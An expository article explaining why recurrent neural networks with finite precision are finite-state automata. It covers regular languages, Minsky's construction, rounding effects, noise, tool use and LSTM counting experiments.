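# Finite-precision recurrent networks as finite-state machines

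## Automata, recurrent networks and machine tables

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence, such as the words of a text, one symbol at a time. From each step to the next it carries a vector of fixed size, its hidden state, which is its only record of what it has read so far. A finite automaton, or finite-state machine, has finitely many states, a start state, and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. A recurrent network is a finite automaton if it has finite precision, meaning that every stored number has a fixed number of bits, however long the input is. Its hidden state then has only finitely many possible values.

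Computer scientists care that finite-precision recurrent networks are finite-state machines because automata theory establishes exactly which tasks such machines can perform. Philosophers of mind care because Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s that mental states are states of a machine of roughly this kind, and because some of today's language models are recurrent. Most, however, are transformers, whose memory grows with the length of the text.

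### Finite automata

The theory of finite automata began with the idealized nerve cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. Its modern form dates from 1959, when Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, treated a machine as a black box that takes in a finite string of symbols and outputs yes or no. They ignored wires and relays and considered only which internal state the machine is in when each symbol arrives and at the end. They remarked that a real machine may have billions of states, but the theory requires only that the number be finite.

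The lecture notes of Erickson (2025), in *Finite-State Machines*, list five components of a deterministic finite automaton:

- a finite set Σ of input symbols, the alphabet;
- a finite set Q of states;
- a start state s, which is one of the states in Q;
- a transition function δ, which assigns to every state q and every symbol a exactly one next state δ(q, a);
- a set A of accepting states, which is a subset of Q.

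The automaton begins in s and reads the string from left to right, moving from q to δ(q, a) each time it reads a symbol a. It accepts the string if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol, and rejects it otherwise. The automaton is called deterministic because δ and the string together fix every move.

A small example used throughout is an automaton that reads strings of 0s and 1s and accepts a string exactly when the number of 1s in it is even. It needs only two states, "even" and "odd". "Even" is both the start state and the only accepting state.

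| Current state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Answer if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd | accept |
| Odd | Odd | Even | reject |

On the string 1001, the automaton moves from Even to Odd, stays in Odd for both 0s, and returns to Even on the last 1, so it accepts. On 1011, it moves from Even to Odd, stays there for the 0, returns to Even on the next 1, and ends in Odd, so it rejects. It accepts the empty string because zero is even and the start state is accepting.

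To prove that the automaton is correct for every string, we can rename Even as 0 and Odd as 1. The transition function is then δ(q, a) = (q + a) mod 2, and the state after any string is the number of 1s in it, modulo 2. This holds for the empty string, and if it holds for some string, it still holds after one more symbol, because the symbol adds the same amount, modulo 2, to the count and to the state. Erickson gives this proof for the automaton that accepts strings with an odd number of 1s, which has the same states and transitions but has Odd as its accepting state.

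Rabin and Scott called the list of transitions a "table of moves" and observed that it describes essentially the whole action of the machine. In the philosophical sense, a machine table is the full list of an automaton's states, transitions and outputs. The parity automaton outputs only a yes or a no, at the end. Transducers are more general automata that emit a symbol at every step. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) use them to model the layers of a recurrent network in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*.

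The table may be far too long to write down, but every theorem about finite automata still applies to the machine. Erickson's example is Rubik's cube, which he treats as an automaton with twelve input symbols, one for each quarter turn of a face. It has about 519 quintillion states, including arrangements that one can reach only by taking the cube apart.

### Regular languages and a limit on them

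In this theory a language is any set of strings, and a language is regular if some finite automaton accepts every string in it and rejects every other string. A one-state automaton that accepts everything does not recognize the language of strings with an even number of 1s, even though it accepts all of them, because it also accepts strings with an odd number. The strings that contain the substring 11 form a regular language, and so do the binary numerals for multiples of 5, for which Erickson builds a five-state automaton that keeps track of the remainder.

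Many easily described languages are not regular. The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, the set of strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle: k + 1 objects cannot go into k boxes without two sharing a box.

Suppose that an automaton with k states accepts exactly these strings. Consider the k + 1 strings that consist of zero to k a's. There are more strings than states, so two of the strings, aⁱ and aʲ with i ≠ j, must take the automaton from its start state to the same state. The next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol, so reading i b's after either string also leads to the same state. But the automaton must accept aⁱbⁱ and reject aʲbⁱ, and a state cannot be both accepting and rejecting, so no such automaton exists.

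The proof holds however large k is. An automaton with a trillion states can handle larger n than one with three states, but it still fails on some string. The proof does require that n have no upper limit. If n cannot exceed 100, the language has finitely many strings, and Rabin and Scott showed that every finite set of strings is regular.

### The minimal automaton

The pigeonhole proof works because an automaton's only memory is its current state. Once two input histories have led to the same state, no later input can distinguish them. Conversely, one can start from a language and ask which histories an automaton that recognizes it must distinguish.

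Two strings x and y are equivalent with respect to a language if, for every string z, either xz and yz both belong to the language or neither does. This relation divides all strings into classes. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular if and only if the number of classes is finite, and this number is also the smallest number of states with which a deterministic automaton can recognize the language. The automaton of that size is unique except for the names of its states, and it is called the minimal automaton.

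The classes can serve as the automaton's states, with the class of the empty string as the start state. When the automaton reads a symbol a, it moves from the class of x to the class of xa. Any member of the class can be used as x, because if no continuation separates x from y, then none separates xa from ya. The accepting states are the classes whose members belong to the language.

Parity has two classes of histories. The histories 11, 0110 and the empty string all contain an even number of 1s, so the same continuation leads to the same answer after each of them, and the automaton accepts exactly when that continuation has an even number of 1s. The histories 1 and 0100 contain an odd number of 1s and belong to the other class. The empty continuation already separates them from the first three, since the automaton must accept 11 and reject 1.

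An automaton can also be larger than it needs to be. For example, an automaton that counts 1s modulo 4, with states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and accepts in states 0 and 2 recognizes the same language as the two-state automaton. The empty string puts it in state 0 and the string 11 puts it in state 2, but whatever string follows, it gives the same answer from either state. Merging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 gives back Even and Odd. Erickson gives a larger example, the strings that contain 11, for which a straightforward construction has fourteen states and the minimal automaton has three. A description of behaviour therefore determines the minimal automaton, but the machine that produces the behaviour may have many more states.

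The language aⁿbⁿ has infinitely many classes, because appending i b's distinguishes i a's from any other number of a's, so each number of a's needs its own class. This is the pigeonhole argument in different terms. The theorem also helps make the everyday notion of a state precise. Rosenberg (2006) describes a system's state as the part of its history that it needs to behave correctly in the future.

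### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network follows the same pattern with vectors in place of named states. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, write the general form as a single function R, which takes the previous hidden state and the current input and returns the new hidden state:

hₜ = R(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is a vector representing the t-th input symbol, and h₀ is a fixed starting vector, often all zeros. Training sets the numerical parameters of R, and the trained network applies the same R at every step. A recognizer adds a function f that maps the last hidden state to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). In a language model, this function instead gives a probability for each possible next symbol. Many networks have several layers, each with its own vector, and the hidden state is then all of these vectors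 together.

The starting vector h₀ thus corresponds to the start state, R to the transition function, and f to the choice of accepting states. The only other requirement for a finite automaton is that it have finitely many states, and a network with exact real numbers does not meet it because its state vector has infinitely many possible values. Finite precision limits the vector to finitely many values, so every language that a finite-precision recurrent network recognizes is regular, as Nowak and colleagues note.

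Architectures differ in what R does. The Elman network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, is the simplest:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

W and U are matrices of trained parameters, b is a trained vector, and tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) computes a proposed new state nₜ and then takes a weighted average of it and the old state, hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ nₜ, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The weights zₜ, called a gate, lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the input and the old state.

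The long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a second vector, the memory cell, which it updates as cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ, where gₜ is again a proposal. The gates fₜ and iₜ are independent of each other, so the cell can keep its old content in full and add to it. In a GRU, giving more weight to the proposal always reduces the weight on the old state.

A state-space model drops the squashing function from the recurrence. Its update is linear in the hidden state:

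hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ) xₜ

The coefficients A and B may depend on the input, as they do in Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba. A model with input-dependent coefficients can implement the parity automaton with a single number as its hidden state. The hidden state starts at 1, B is zero, and A is −1 when the input symbol is 1 and +1 when it is 0. Each 1 flips the sign, so the hidden state is 1 after an even number of 1s and −1 after an odd number.

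A recurrent network summarizes the past in a vector of fixed size, but a transformer computes a set of vectors for each token (a word or a piece of a word) and stores them in a key-value cache. To process the next token, it takes weighted averages over the stored vectors of all the tokens so far. The cache therefore grows with every token until the text fills the context window, the longest stretch of text that the model can take into account. For this reason, Nowak and colleagues restrict their results to recurrent architectures. Their analysis would cover transformers only if someone first recast a transformer as a recurrent model.

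A growing record does not necessarily make a machine more powerful. Rabin and Scott also studied an automaton that can move back and forth along its input and reread any part of it, and proved that it recognizes only regular languages. A one-way automaton with enough states can keep in its state whatever information the two-way automaton gets by going back. This result does not apply directly to transformers, which store vectors computed from the text rather than the text itself and read all of them at once.

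### Machine tables and minds

Putnam proposed machine-state functionalism, the view that to be in a mental state, such as pain, is to be in a certain state of a machine table that one realizes. On this view, a brain and a computer could share a mental state despite their different materials, provided that the states of each follow one another and produce outputs as the table specifies. If mental states are machine states, does it matter that one kind of language model has a fixed, finite set of states, while another keeps a growing record of its input?

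## Why finite precision makes a recurrent network an automaton

### Counting the states

Suppose that a recurrent network's hidden state consists of D numbers, each stored in k bits. The hidden state then takes up kD bits, so it has at most 2^(kD) possible values. A finite automaton with 2^(kD) states can therefore represent the network, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*.

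The automaton has one state for each pattern of kD bits. As before, h₀ gives the start state and f the accepting states, and the transition function is the network's update rule:

δ(h, a) = R(h, x), where x is the vector that represents the symbol a.

The automaton and the network start from the same vector and apply the same rule to the same symbols, so after every string the automaton's state is the network's hidden state. The two therefore accept the same strings. This holds whatever R computes, so it covers Elman networks, GRUs, LSTMs and state-space models. It also holds whether the bits encode fractions or whole numbers.

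A recurrent network with two layers of 50 units has a hidden state of 100 numbers. If each number is stored in 32 bits, the hidden state takes up 3,200 bits and can have at most 2^3200 values (about 2 × 10^963). An LSTM of the same size also stores a memory cell for each unit, which doubles the number of bits and squares the maximum number of states.

The bound counts all bit patterns, but a network may never reach most of them. In an Elman network, for example, tanh produces only values between −1 and 1, and about half of the patterns in the standard 32-bit format do not represent numbers in that range. Excluding them removes about one bit per number and leaves about 2^3100 states. The network may reach only a small fraction of these, and the minimal automaton for its behaviour may have even fewer states.

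### Constant input ends in a cycle

If a network with N possible hidden states reads the same symbol repeatedly, its hidden state eventually cycles. The N + 1 hidden states h₀ to h_N cannot all be different, so hᵢ = hⱼ for some i < j ≤ N. Because the symbol never changes, each hidden state determines the next, so hᵢ₊₁ = hⱼ₊₁, hᵢ₊₂ = hⱼ₊₂ and so on, and the network repeats the states hᵢ to hⱼ₋₁ forever. For example, the parity automaton alternates between Even and Odd if it reads only 1s, and stays in its current state if it reads only 0s.

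A network with exact real numbers can run forever without repeating a hidden state. For example, if the hidden state is a single number that starts at 1 and each update halves it, it runs through 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. In the standard 32-bit floating-point format, the smallest positive number is 2^−149, so the 150th halving gives 0, and the hidden state stays at 0 from then on.

The cycle may begin very late. A network that had made a billion updates per second since the Big Bang would have passed through about 4 × 10^26 hidden states, a negligible fraction of the 10^963 possible ones. The guarantee of a cycle therefore does not help predict what a large network does on texts of realistic length.

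The same argument applies to any repeating pattern of symbols, if we treat one pass through the pattern as a single step. It also applies to a language model that always outputs its most probable next token and takes that token as its next input, because the hidden state then determines the input. Unless such a model stops, its text must eventually repeat in a cycle, though a model that samples its tokens at random can leave the cycle.

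### From automata back to networks

Conversely, every finite automaton has a finite-precision recurrent network that accepts the same strings. The standard construction comes from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite his 1967 work, while *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (Svete and Cotterell, 2023) traces the construction to 1954.

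The network consists of threshold units, which output 1 if their total input is greater than 0 and output 0 otherwise. It has one unit for each pair of a state q and a symbol a. That unit is on (has the value 1) when the automaton has just entered q by reading a, so exactly one unit is on at any time. At each step the unit for q and a adds up three terms:

- 1 if the current state leads to q on the symbol a, and 0 otherwise;
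- 1 if the next symbol is a, and 0 otherwise;
- the constant −1.

The total is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 or −1 otherwise, so the unit turns on exactly when the automaton would enter q by reading a. The connections between units supply the first term. The weight from the unit for state p and symbol b to the unit for q and a is 1 if δ(p, a) = q and 0 otherwise. This weight does not depend on the earlier symbol b, because the automaton's next state depends only on p and a.

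The parity automaton has two states and two symbols, so its network has four units:

- Even-0 turns on if the state is Even and the next symbol is 0.
- Even-1 turns on if the state is Odd and the next symbol is 1.
- Odd-0 turns on if the state is Odd and the next symbol is 0.
- Odd-1 turns on if the state is Even and the next symbol is 1.

The network starts with Even-0 on, although Even-1 would work equally well. It accepts if either Even unit is on at the end. The table gives each unit's total input as the network reads 1011.

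| Symbol read | Even-0 | Even-1 | Odd-0 | Odd-1 | Unit now on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | | Even-0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Odd-1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Odd-0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Even-1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Odd-1 |

The network ends with Odd-1 on and rejects the string, which contains three 1s. Its four one-bit units have 2^4 = 16 possible patterns, but the network reaches only the four in which a single unit is on. These four merge into two states in the minimal automaton.

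A single threshold unit for "odd" would not work, because it would have to turn on when exactly one of two conditions holds: the old state is Odd, or the next symbol is 1. Suppose the conditions have weights u and v and the constant is b. The unit must turn on for either condition alone, so u + b > 0 and v + b > 0. It must stay off when neither holds, so b ≤ 0. Adding the first two inequalities gives u + v + 2b > 0, so u + v + b > −b ≥ 0. The unit therefore also turns on when both conditions hold, when it should stay off. Minsky's construction avoids this problem because each unit only has to detect that two conditions hold together, which a threshold unit can do.

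Trained networks use smooth functions such as tanh instead of thresholds, but finite precision removes the difference. If we change the constant from −1 to −1.5 and multiply the weights and the constant by 20, every total is −30, −10 or 10. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh of these totals rounds to exactly −1 or 1, so the unit again has two values. A further adjustment of the weights compensates for the unit's output being −1 instead of 0.

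The construction needs one unit for each pair of state and symbol. A network of D threshold units has 2^D possible activation patterns, but it cannot realize every automaton with 2^D states because it has too few weights to specify an arbitrary transition table of that size. Svete and Cotterell cite a 1995 result by Piotr Indyk that reduces the factor of N, the number of states, to √N. They prove that this reduction does not carry over to language models, because an automaton used as a language model can have unrelated next-symbol probabilities in each state, and a network needs on the order of N units to store them all.

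### Why Turing completeness does not conflict

A Turing machine is a finite automaton that reads and writes an unlimited tape one cell at a time. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, and that about 1,000 units are enough for a universal one. This property, called Turing completeness, seems to contradict the claim that recurrent networks are finite automata.

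The simulation stores the tape in the digits of numbers. The tape on each side of the machine's current position works like a stack, where the machine adds and removes symbols at one end. The network represents each stack as a number g between 0 and 1. To push a 0 onto the stack, the network replaces g with g/4 + 1/4, and to push a 1 it replaces g with g/4 + 3/4. In base 4, this moves the digits of g one place to the right and puts a 1 or a 3 in front. Pushing three 0s onto an empty stack gives 1/4, 5/16 and 21/64, which are 0.1, 0.11 and 0.111 in base 4. To remove the top symbol, the network multiplies g by 4 and subtracts the first digit.

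Every push makes the number g two binary digits longer, so the stack needs unbounded precision. Weiss and colleagues estimate that 32-bit floating-point numbers reach their limit after roughly 15 pushes of 0. The exact count is slightly lower for the standard format, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. After 12 pushes, g has 23 significant digits. The 13th push would require 25, and rounding returns g to its value after the 12th. Further pushes of 0 also leave g unchanged, so the network cannot distinguish 12 zeros from 13.

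The proof also requires unbounded time. Weiss and colleagues point out that the simulating network reads the whole input and then computes for as long as it needs, whereas networks that process language usually make one update per symbol. But extra time does not make a finite-precision network more powerful than a finite automaton. The network's hidden state at the end of the input determines everything it does afterwards, so we can mark as accepting every hidden state from which it eventually accepts, and the result is an ordinary finite automaton. A network with exact numbers can recognize aⁿbⁿ, which no finite automaton can, and it needs no extra time to do so because it can push a symbol for each a and remove one for each b.

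*Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) summarizes how a recurrent network's computational power depends on its weights when each unit's output is a linear function cut off at 0 and 1. With integer weights, the units take only the values 0 and 1, and the networks recognize exactly the regular languages. With rational weights, they match Turing machines. With arbitrary real weights and exponential time, they can compute any function, including ones no Turing machine can compute, because the infinitely many digits of a weight can store the answers. Bounding the precision of the units' values reduces the networks' power to that of finite automata.

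Some theorists instead let precision grow slowly with input length. If the network uses c·log₂(n) bits per number on an input of length n, the bound 2^(kD) becomes n^(cD). The number of states grows with the input, so no single finite automaton covers all lengths. This differs from ordinary hardware only on very long inputs, since a 32-bit integer can index about four billion positions.

### Rounding and the order of operations

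An automaton has exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The written formula for a network's update does not guarantee this, because computers round. In exact arithmetic the grouping of a sum makes no difference. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it does, as Nowak and colleagues illustrate:

(1 + 2^24) − 2^24 = 0, but 1 + (2^24 − 2^24) = 1.

The number 2^24 + 1 needs 25 significant binary digits, and the format has 24, so the hardware rounds it to 2^24. Each unit in a 50-unit layer adds up dozens of products at every step, and rounding can make the sum depend on the order of addition.

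Nowak and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a network to have a well-defined transition function. The order of operations within each update must be fixed, and each update must finish before the next one begins. Bergsträßer and colleagues likewise restrict their claims about fixed precision to a fixed, deterministic order of operations. Any fixed order satisfies the requirement, although different orders may produce different automata.

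Rounding and overflow can change what kind of function the update is. Many programs that use whole numbers clamp results outside an allowed range, say −127 to 127, to the nearest value in that range. If such a program subtracts 127 from a number, clamps the result and adds 127 back, it turns 5 into −122 and back into 5, but it turns −5 into −132, clamps this to −127 and ends with 0. Without clamping, the subtraction and addition would cancel, but with it they replace every negative number with 0. Nowak and colleagues use this to show that an update that looks linear can simulate any finite automaton if the clamping happens at the right points. The transition function is therefore the update as the machine carries it out, including every rounding step.

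The second condition matters for state-space models, because programs often do not run them one step at a time. Each update has the form A h + b, and two updates in a row give another update of the same form:

A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

A program can therefore combine steps 1 and 2, steps 3 and 4, and so on at the same time, then keep combining the results in pairs, which covers 1,024 steps in 10 rounds. This procedure, called a parallel scan, speeds up training and the processing of long prompts. The model still has to generate text one step at a time, because each token depends on the one before.

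Stepwise updates and a scan give the same result with exact numbers, but with rounding they may not. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that starts at 1, and A is always 1. The input has two symbols; the first adds 2^24 and the second subtracts it. Step by step, the hidden state goes from 1 to 2^24, because rounding drops the 1, and then to 0. A scan that combines the two updates first adds 0 in total, so the hidden state ends at 1. If the network accepts when its hidden state is 1, the scan accepts this input and the stepwise program rejects it.

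The same weights can therefore give two different machines. If the rounding differences never change an answer, the two procedures still have the same minimal automaton, but one has to show this for each network. The problem does not arise for integers that wrap around when they overflow. Nowak and colleagues note that grouping does not change the result in this arithmetic, so the scan and the stepwise program always agree.

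Whether the scan is a finite automaton depends on how it divides the text. If the scan works in blocks of fixed length and passes the hidden state from each block to the next, an automaton can imitate it by storing the last hidden state passed on and the symbols of the current block. If a single scan covers the whole text, an automaton reading from left to right would have to store a partial result for each round of combining. The number of rounds grows with the length of the text, so the bound 2^(kD) no longer applies.

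### Hardware that varies the order

Nowak and colleagues warn that hardware and compilers may change the order of operations from one run to the next. For example, a graphics processor (GPU) may divide a long sum among many parallel threads and add their results in the order they finish. The same hidden state and symbol can then lead to different next states, which violates the first condition.

The network is then a nondeterministic automaton with finitely many states. Finitely many numbers can be added in only finitely many orders, so each pair of state and input symbol has a finite set of possible next states. Rabin and Scott showed that nondeterministic finite automata also recognize only regular languages, because a deterministic automaton can track the set of states the nondeterministic one might be in. N states have only 2^N subsets, so the deterministic automaton is also finite.

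For a network running on a GPU, this construction gives two regular languages, one containing the strings that the network accepts on every possible run and the other containing those it accepts on at least one. If a string is only in the second language, the network can accept it on one run and reject it on another.

We can also restore determinism by treating the order of operations as a second input. The current state, the symbol and the order then determine the next state, and all three come from finite sets. If the order is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and symbol, the network is a probabilistic finite automaton. The network therefore still has finitely many states when the order varies, but the weights and the text may no longer determine its path through them.

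### Noisy analog networks

The count of bit patterns applies only to digital hardware, because an analog circuit or a nerve cell does not store its values in a fixed number of bits. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that noise limits analog systems in the same way. In their model, the state is a point with real-valued coordinates in a bounded region, and random noise moves it after every update. The system recognizes a language if, for some fixed margin ρ > 0, it accepts every string in the language with probability at least 1/2 + ρ and every other string with probability at most 1/2 − ρ. Every language it recognizes in this sense is regular, however weak the noise, even if the weights are arbitrary real numbers and the computing time is unlimited.

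The proof uses the probability distribution over states that each string produces. If two strings produce nearly the same distribution, no continuation can separate them by the required margin, because further noisy updates never make two distributions easier to tell apart. Noise also smooths the distributions, so finitely many of them closely approximate all the others. The strings therefore fall into finitely many classes, and no continuation can separate two strings in the same class. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the language is regular.

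The noise has to spread the state smoothly over a range of values, at least piecewise. How far it moves the state matters less. Maass and Orponen observe that noise sending a value x to a point very near −x seems less harmful than noise scattering x over a wider interval around itself. A network can undo a sign change but not recover digits that the noise has erased.

They also correct an earlier proof. In 1996 Mike Casey claimed the result for networks with bounded noise and perfectly reliable answers. His argument assumed that a closed and bounded region can hold only finitely many non-overlapping pieces with some interior. That is false, because infinitely many non-overlapping intervals fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on.

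Noise can also make a network weaker than a finite automaton. Maass and Orponen show that for every regular language, some analog network recognizes it with perfect reliability if the noise never moves any coordinate by more than a small amount that depends on the language. Gaussian noise has no such limit, and Maass and Sontag proved that networks with Gaussian noise cannot recognize even the language of strings that begin with 0, although a digital network only needs to remember whether the first symbol was 0. At every step the noise may erase the memory of the first symbol, and on a long enough string it almost certainly does.

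### Inputs and memory outside the network

The definition of a finite automaton also requires a finite alphabet. Language models meet this condition because they read tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A network that reads sound or sensor data receives vectors of numbers instead, but a vector of m k-bit numbers can take at most 2^(km) values, so the alphabet is still finite. Even if there were infinitely many inputs, they could affect the state of an N-state network in at most N^N different ways, because each input assigns a next state to every current state.

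A more serious exception is memory that the network can use outside its hidden state. Language models now run programs, search files and write notes that they can read later. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* which tools take a recurrent model beyond finite automata. They treat the model as a finite automaton that first reads its input. At each step after that, it outputs a token, stops, or sends a command to a tool and receives a reply. The commands and replies come from finite sets.

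The tool adds no power in this sense if it has a finite memory with M possible contents and processes the model's input as a finite automaton would. A larger automaton can then carry out every command internally by using the pair of the model's state and the tool's memory as its own state. This takes about log₂(M) extra bits of memory. Without the second condition, a tool with one bit of memory could use unlimited computation to set that bit to the correct answer for any language.

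An unlimited tape adds computational power, even if the model can only read the current cell, write to it and move one cell left or right. The model can then act as the finite control of a Turing machine that uses this tape. To simulate a machine with |Q| states and |Γ| tape symbols, the model needs only on the order of log|Q| + log|Γ| bits of its own memory.

Zubić and colleagues illustrate the gap with the task of deciding whether two consecutive n-bit strings are equal. By the same pigeonhole argument as for aⁿbⁿ, a model without a tool needs at least 2^n states, because with fewer, two different first strings would lead to the same state. The example network with 3,200 bits of hidden state therefore cannot compare strings longer than 3,200 bits. With the tape, one small model solves the task for every n by moving back and forth along the tape and comparing one bit at a time.

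Real tools have finite memory. A one-terabyte disk adds about 8 × 10^12 bits to the network's 3,200. If the rest of the tool is also finite, the network and tool together are still a finite automaton, though a much larger one. They are Turing-complete only if the storage can grow whenever the computation needs more.

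## Counting with finitely many states

A recurrent network with a fixed number of bits per value is a finite automaton, so it cannot recognize aⁿbⁿ for every n. Yet Weiss and colleagues rank finite-precision LSTMs strictly above finite-precision GRUs and tanh Elman networks, because an LSTM can count without limit. They also rank Elman networks that use ReLU, max(0, x), above those that use tanh. In *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, Korsky and Berwick (2019) proved instead that finite-precision ReLU networks recognize exactly the regular languages, and report the same result for GRUs.

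The two papers use the term "finite precision" differently. Korsky and Berwick give each hidden unit a fixed number of bits. Weiss and colleagues rule out the arbitrarily fine fractions needed to simulate a Turing machine, but they assume in their argument about counting that a memory cell can hold any whole number, however large. No real computer meets this assumption, but it leads to correct predictions about which networks learn to count.

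### Counter machines

A counter machine is a finite automaton with one or more counters, each of which holds a whole number. Weiss and colleagues define a simplified k-counter machine, which has:

- a finite alphabet, a finite set of states and a start state;
- k counters, which all start at 0;
- an update rule, which tells the machine for each input symbol whether to add 1 to each counter, subtract 1, reset it to 0 or leave it alone;
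- a transition function, which gives the next state from the current state, the input symbol and whether each counter is 0;
- a set of accepting combinations, each consisting of a state and a list of which counters are 0.

The machine takes one step per symbol and can learn nothing about a counter except whether it is 0.

A machine with one counter and three states can recognize aⁿbⁿ. It starts in state A, moves to state B at the first b, and moves to a permanent rejecting state if an a follows a b. It adds 1 to the counter for each a, subtracts 1 for each b, and accepts if it ends in B with the counter at 0. On aabb the counter goes through 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the machine accepts. On aabbb the counter ends at −1, so the machine rejects. A similar machine can recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ with a second counter that tracks the number of b's minus the number of c's.

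Counter machines cannot recognize palindromes with an x in the middle, such as abbxbba. After n symbols, each counter has one of at most 2n + 1 values, from −n to n. A machine with |Q| states and k counters therefore has at most |Q|(2n + 1)^k configurations, where a configuration is a state together with the values of the counters. With three states and one counter, there are at most 39 configurations after six symbols, but there are 64 strings of six a's and b's. By the same pigeonhole argument as for aⁿbⁿ, two of these strings lead to the same configuration, although the ending that completes one palindrome does not complete the other. The argument works for any number of states and counters, because 2^n eventually exceeds every polynomial in n.

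Counter machines therefore do not fit into the usual ranking of languages by the grammars that generate them. They can recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ but not these palindromes, while context-free grammars, which describe nested structures, can generate the palindromes but not aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

### How an LSTM cell counts

An LSTM updates each memory cell by cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ. The gates f and i come from the sigmoid function, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and the proposal g comes from tanh. These functions saturate when their input is large, which means that their output is at or very near one end of its range. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 20 gives exactly 1 for both functions. Saturated gates provide all the operations of a counter:

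| Forget gate f | Input gate i | New value of the cell | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | cₜ₋₁ + gₜ | add 1 if g = 1, subtract 1 if g = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | cₜ₋₁ | leave the count alone |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | reset |

To count for aⁿbⁿ, the LSTM keeps its input and forget gates at 1 and uses weights that make g equal to 1 on a and −1 on b. On aabb, the cell then takes the values 1, 2, 1 and 0, the same as the counter.

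The rest of the network usually receives tanh(cₜ), multiplied by a third gate, instead of cₜ itself. The network can still test for 0, because tanh(0) is 0 and tanh(1) is about 0.76. But it can't reliably compare two large counts, because tanh(5) and tanh(6) both exceed 0.9999. Weiss and colleagues note that an LSTM that outputs cₜ directly can do both.

A ReLU network can also count, since ReLU has no upper limit. Its units cannot go below 0, so it counts the a's with one unit and the b's with another, and checks whether their difference is 0. In practice such networks are hard to train because their gradients tend to explode.

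### Why GRUs and tanh networks cannot

A GRU computes each new value as a weighted average of the old value, which has weight z, and a proposal n between −1 and 1. The value therefore stays in this range and cannot grow like a count. If the gate z saturates, the unit either keeps its old value or replaces it with the proposal, and neither operation adds 1. Tying an LSTM's input and forget gates by setting i = 1 − f prevents a single cell from counting for the same reason.

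A GRU can store a count as a fraction if its gate does not saturate. For example, with z = 1/2 and n = 0, each a halves the value. But the GRU cannot double the value again for each b, so it needs a second unit to count the b's. It also has to hold its gates at exact intermediate values, so such solutions are hard to find and maintain during training.

A tanh network can approximate a counter with the update hₜ = tanh(hₜ₋₁ + w), where w is positive for a and negative for b, but tanh moves every value towards 0. If each a adds 0.01, the value never exceeds about 0.305, where tanh takes away as much as the next a adds. Steps up and down do not cancel either. With steps of 0.5 and −0.5, the string aabb takes the value from 0 to 0.46, 0.75, 0.24 and then −0.25. Smaller steps can make the errors tolerable for the lengths in the training data, but the count fails on longer strings.

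Perhaps several units could store the count in binary, with a positive value for 1 and a negative value for 0. Weiss and colleagues prove that a tanh network with one layer cannot do this with three or more digits if one symbol must raise the count and another must lower it. The new values have the same signs as Uh + b_up for the first symbol and Uh + b_down for the second, where b_up and b_down are constant vectors. The difference between the two sums is therefore b_up − b_down, whatever the current count. Consider the middle digit:

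- From 1, counting up gives 2 (010) and counting down gives 0 (000), so the middle entry of b_up − b_down must be positive.
- From 3, counting up gives 4 (100) and counting down gives 2 (010), so the same entry must be negative.

A tanh network can still count up to a fixed limit, because Minsky's construction turns any finite automaton into a network. But that network needs separate units for each count. An LSTM counts with one cell, and the same weights that count to 10 also count to 1,000.

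### What trained networks learn

Weiss and colleagues tested whether training finds these solutions. They trained one-layer LSTMs and GRUs with 10 units on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100 and on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with n up to 50. The training data also contained strings with unequal letter counts, which the networks had to reject. The final test used 1,000 strings per language, with n up to 200 for aⁿbⁿ and 150 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The count of each letter in these strings differed from n by at most 2.

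| Language | Network | Performance as n grows | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | LSTM | correct up to n = 256 | 100% |
| aⁿbⁿ | GRU | accepts one b too many for n > 38; rejects aⁿbⁿ for n > 198 | 87.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | LSTM | correct up to n = 100; rejects aⁿbⁿcⁿ for n > 120 | 98.6% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | GRU | already accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹²; rejects aⁿbⁿcⁿ for n > 63 | 86.9% |

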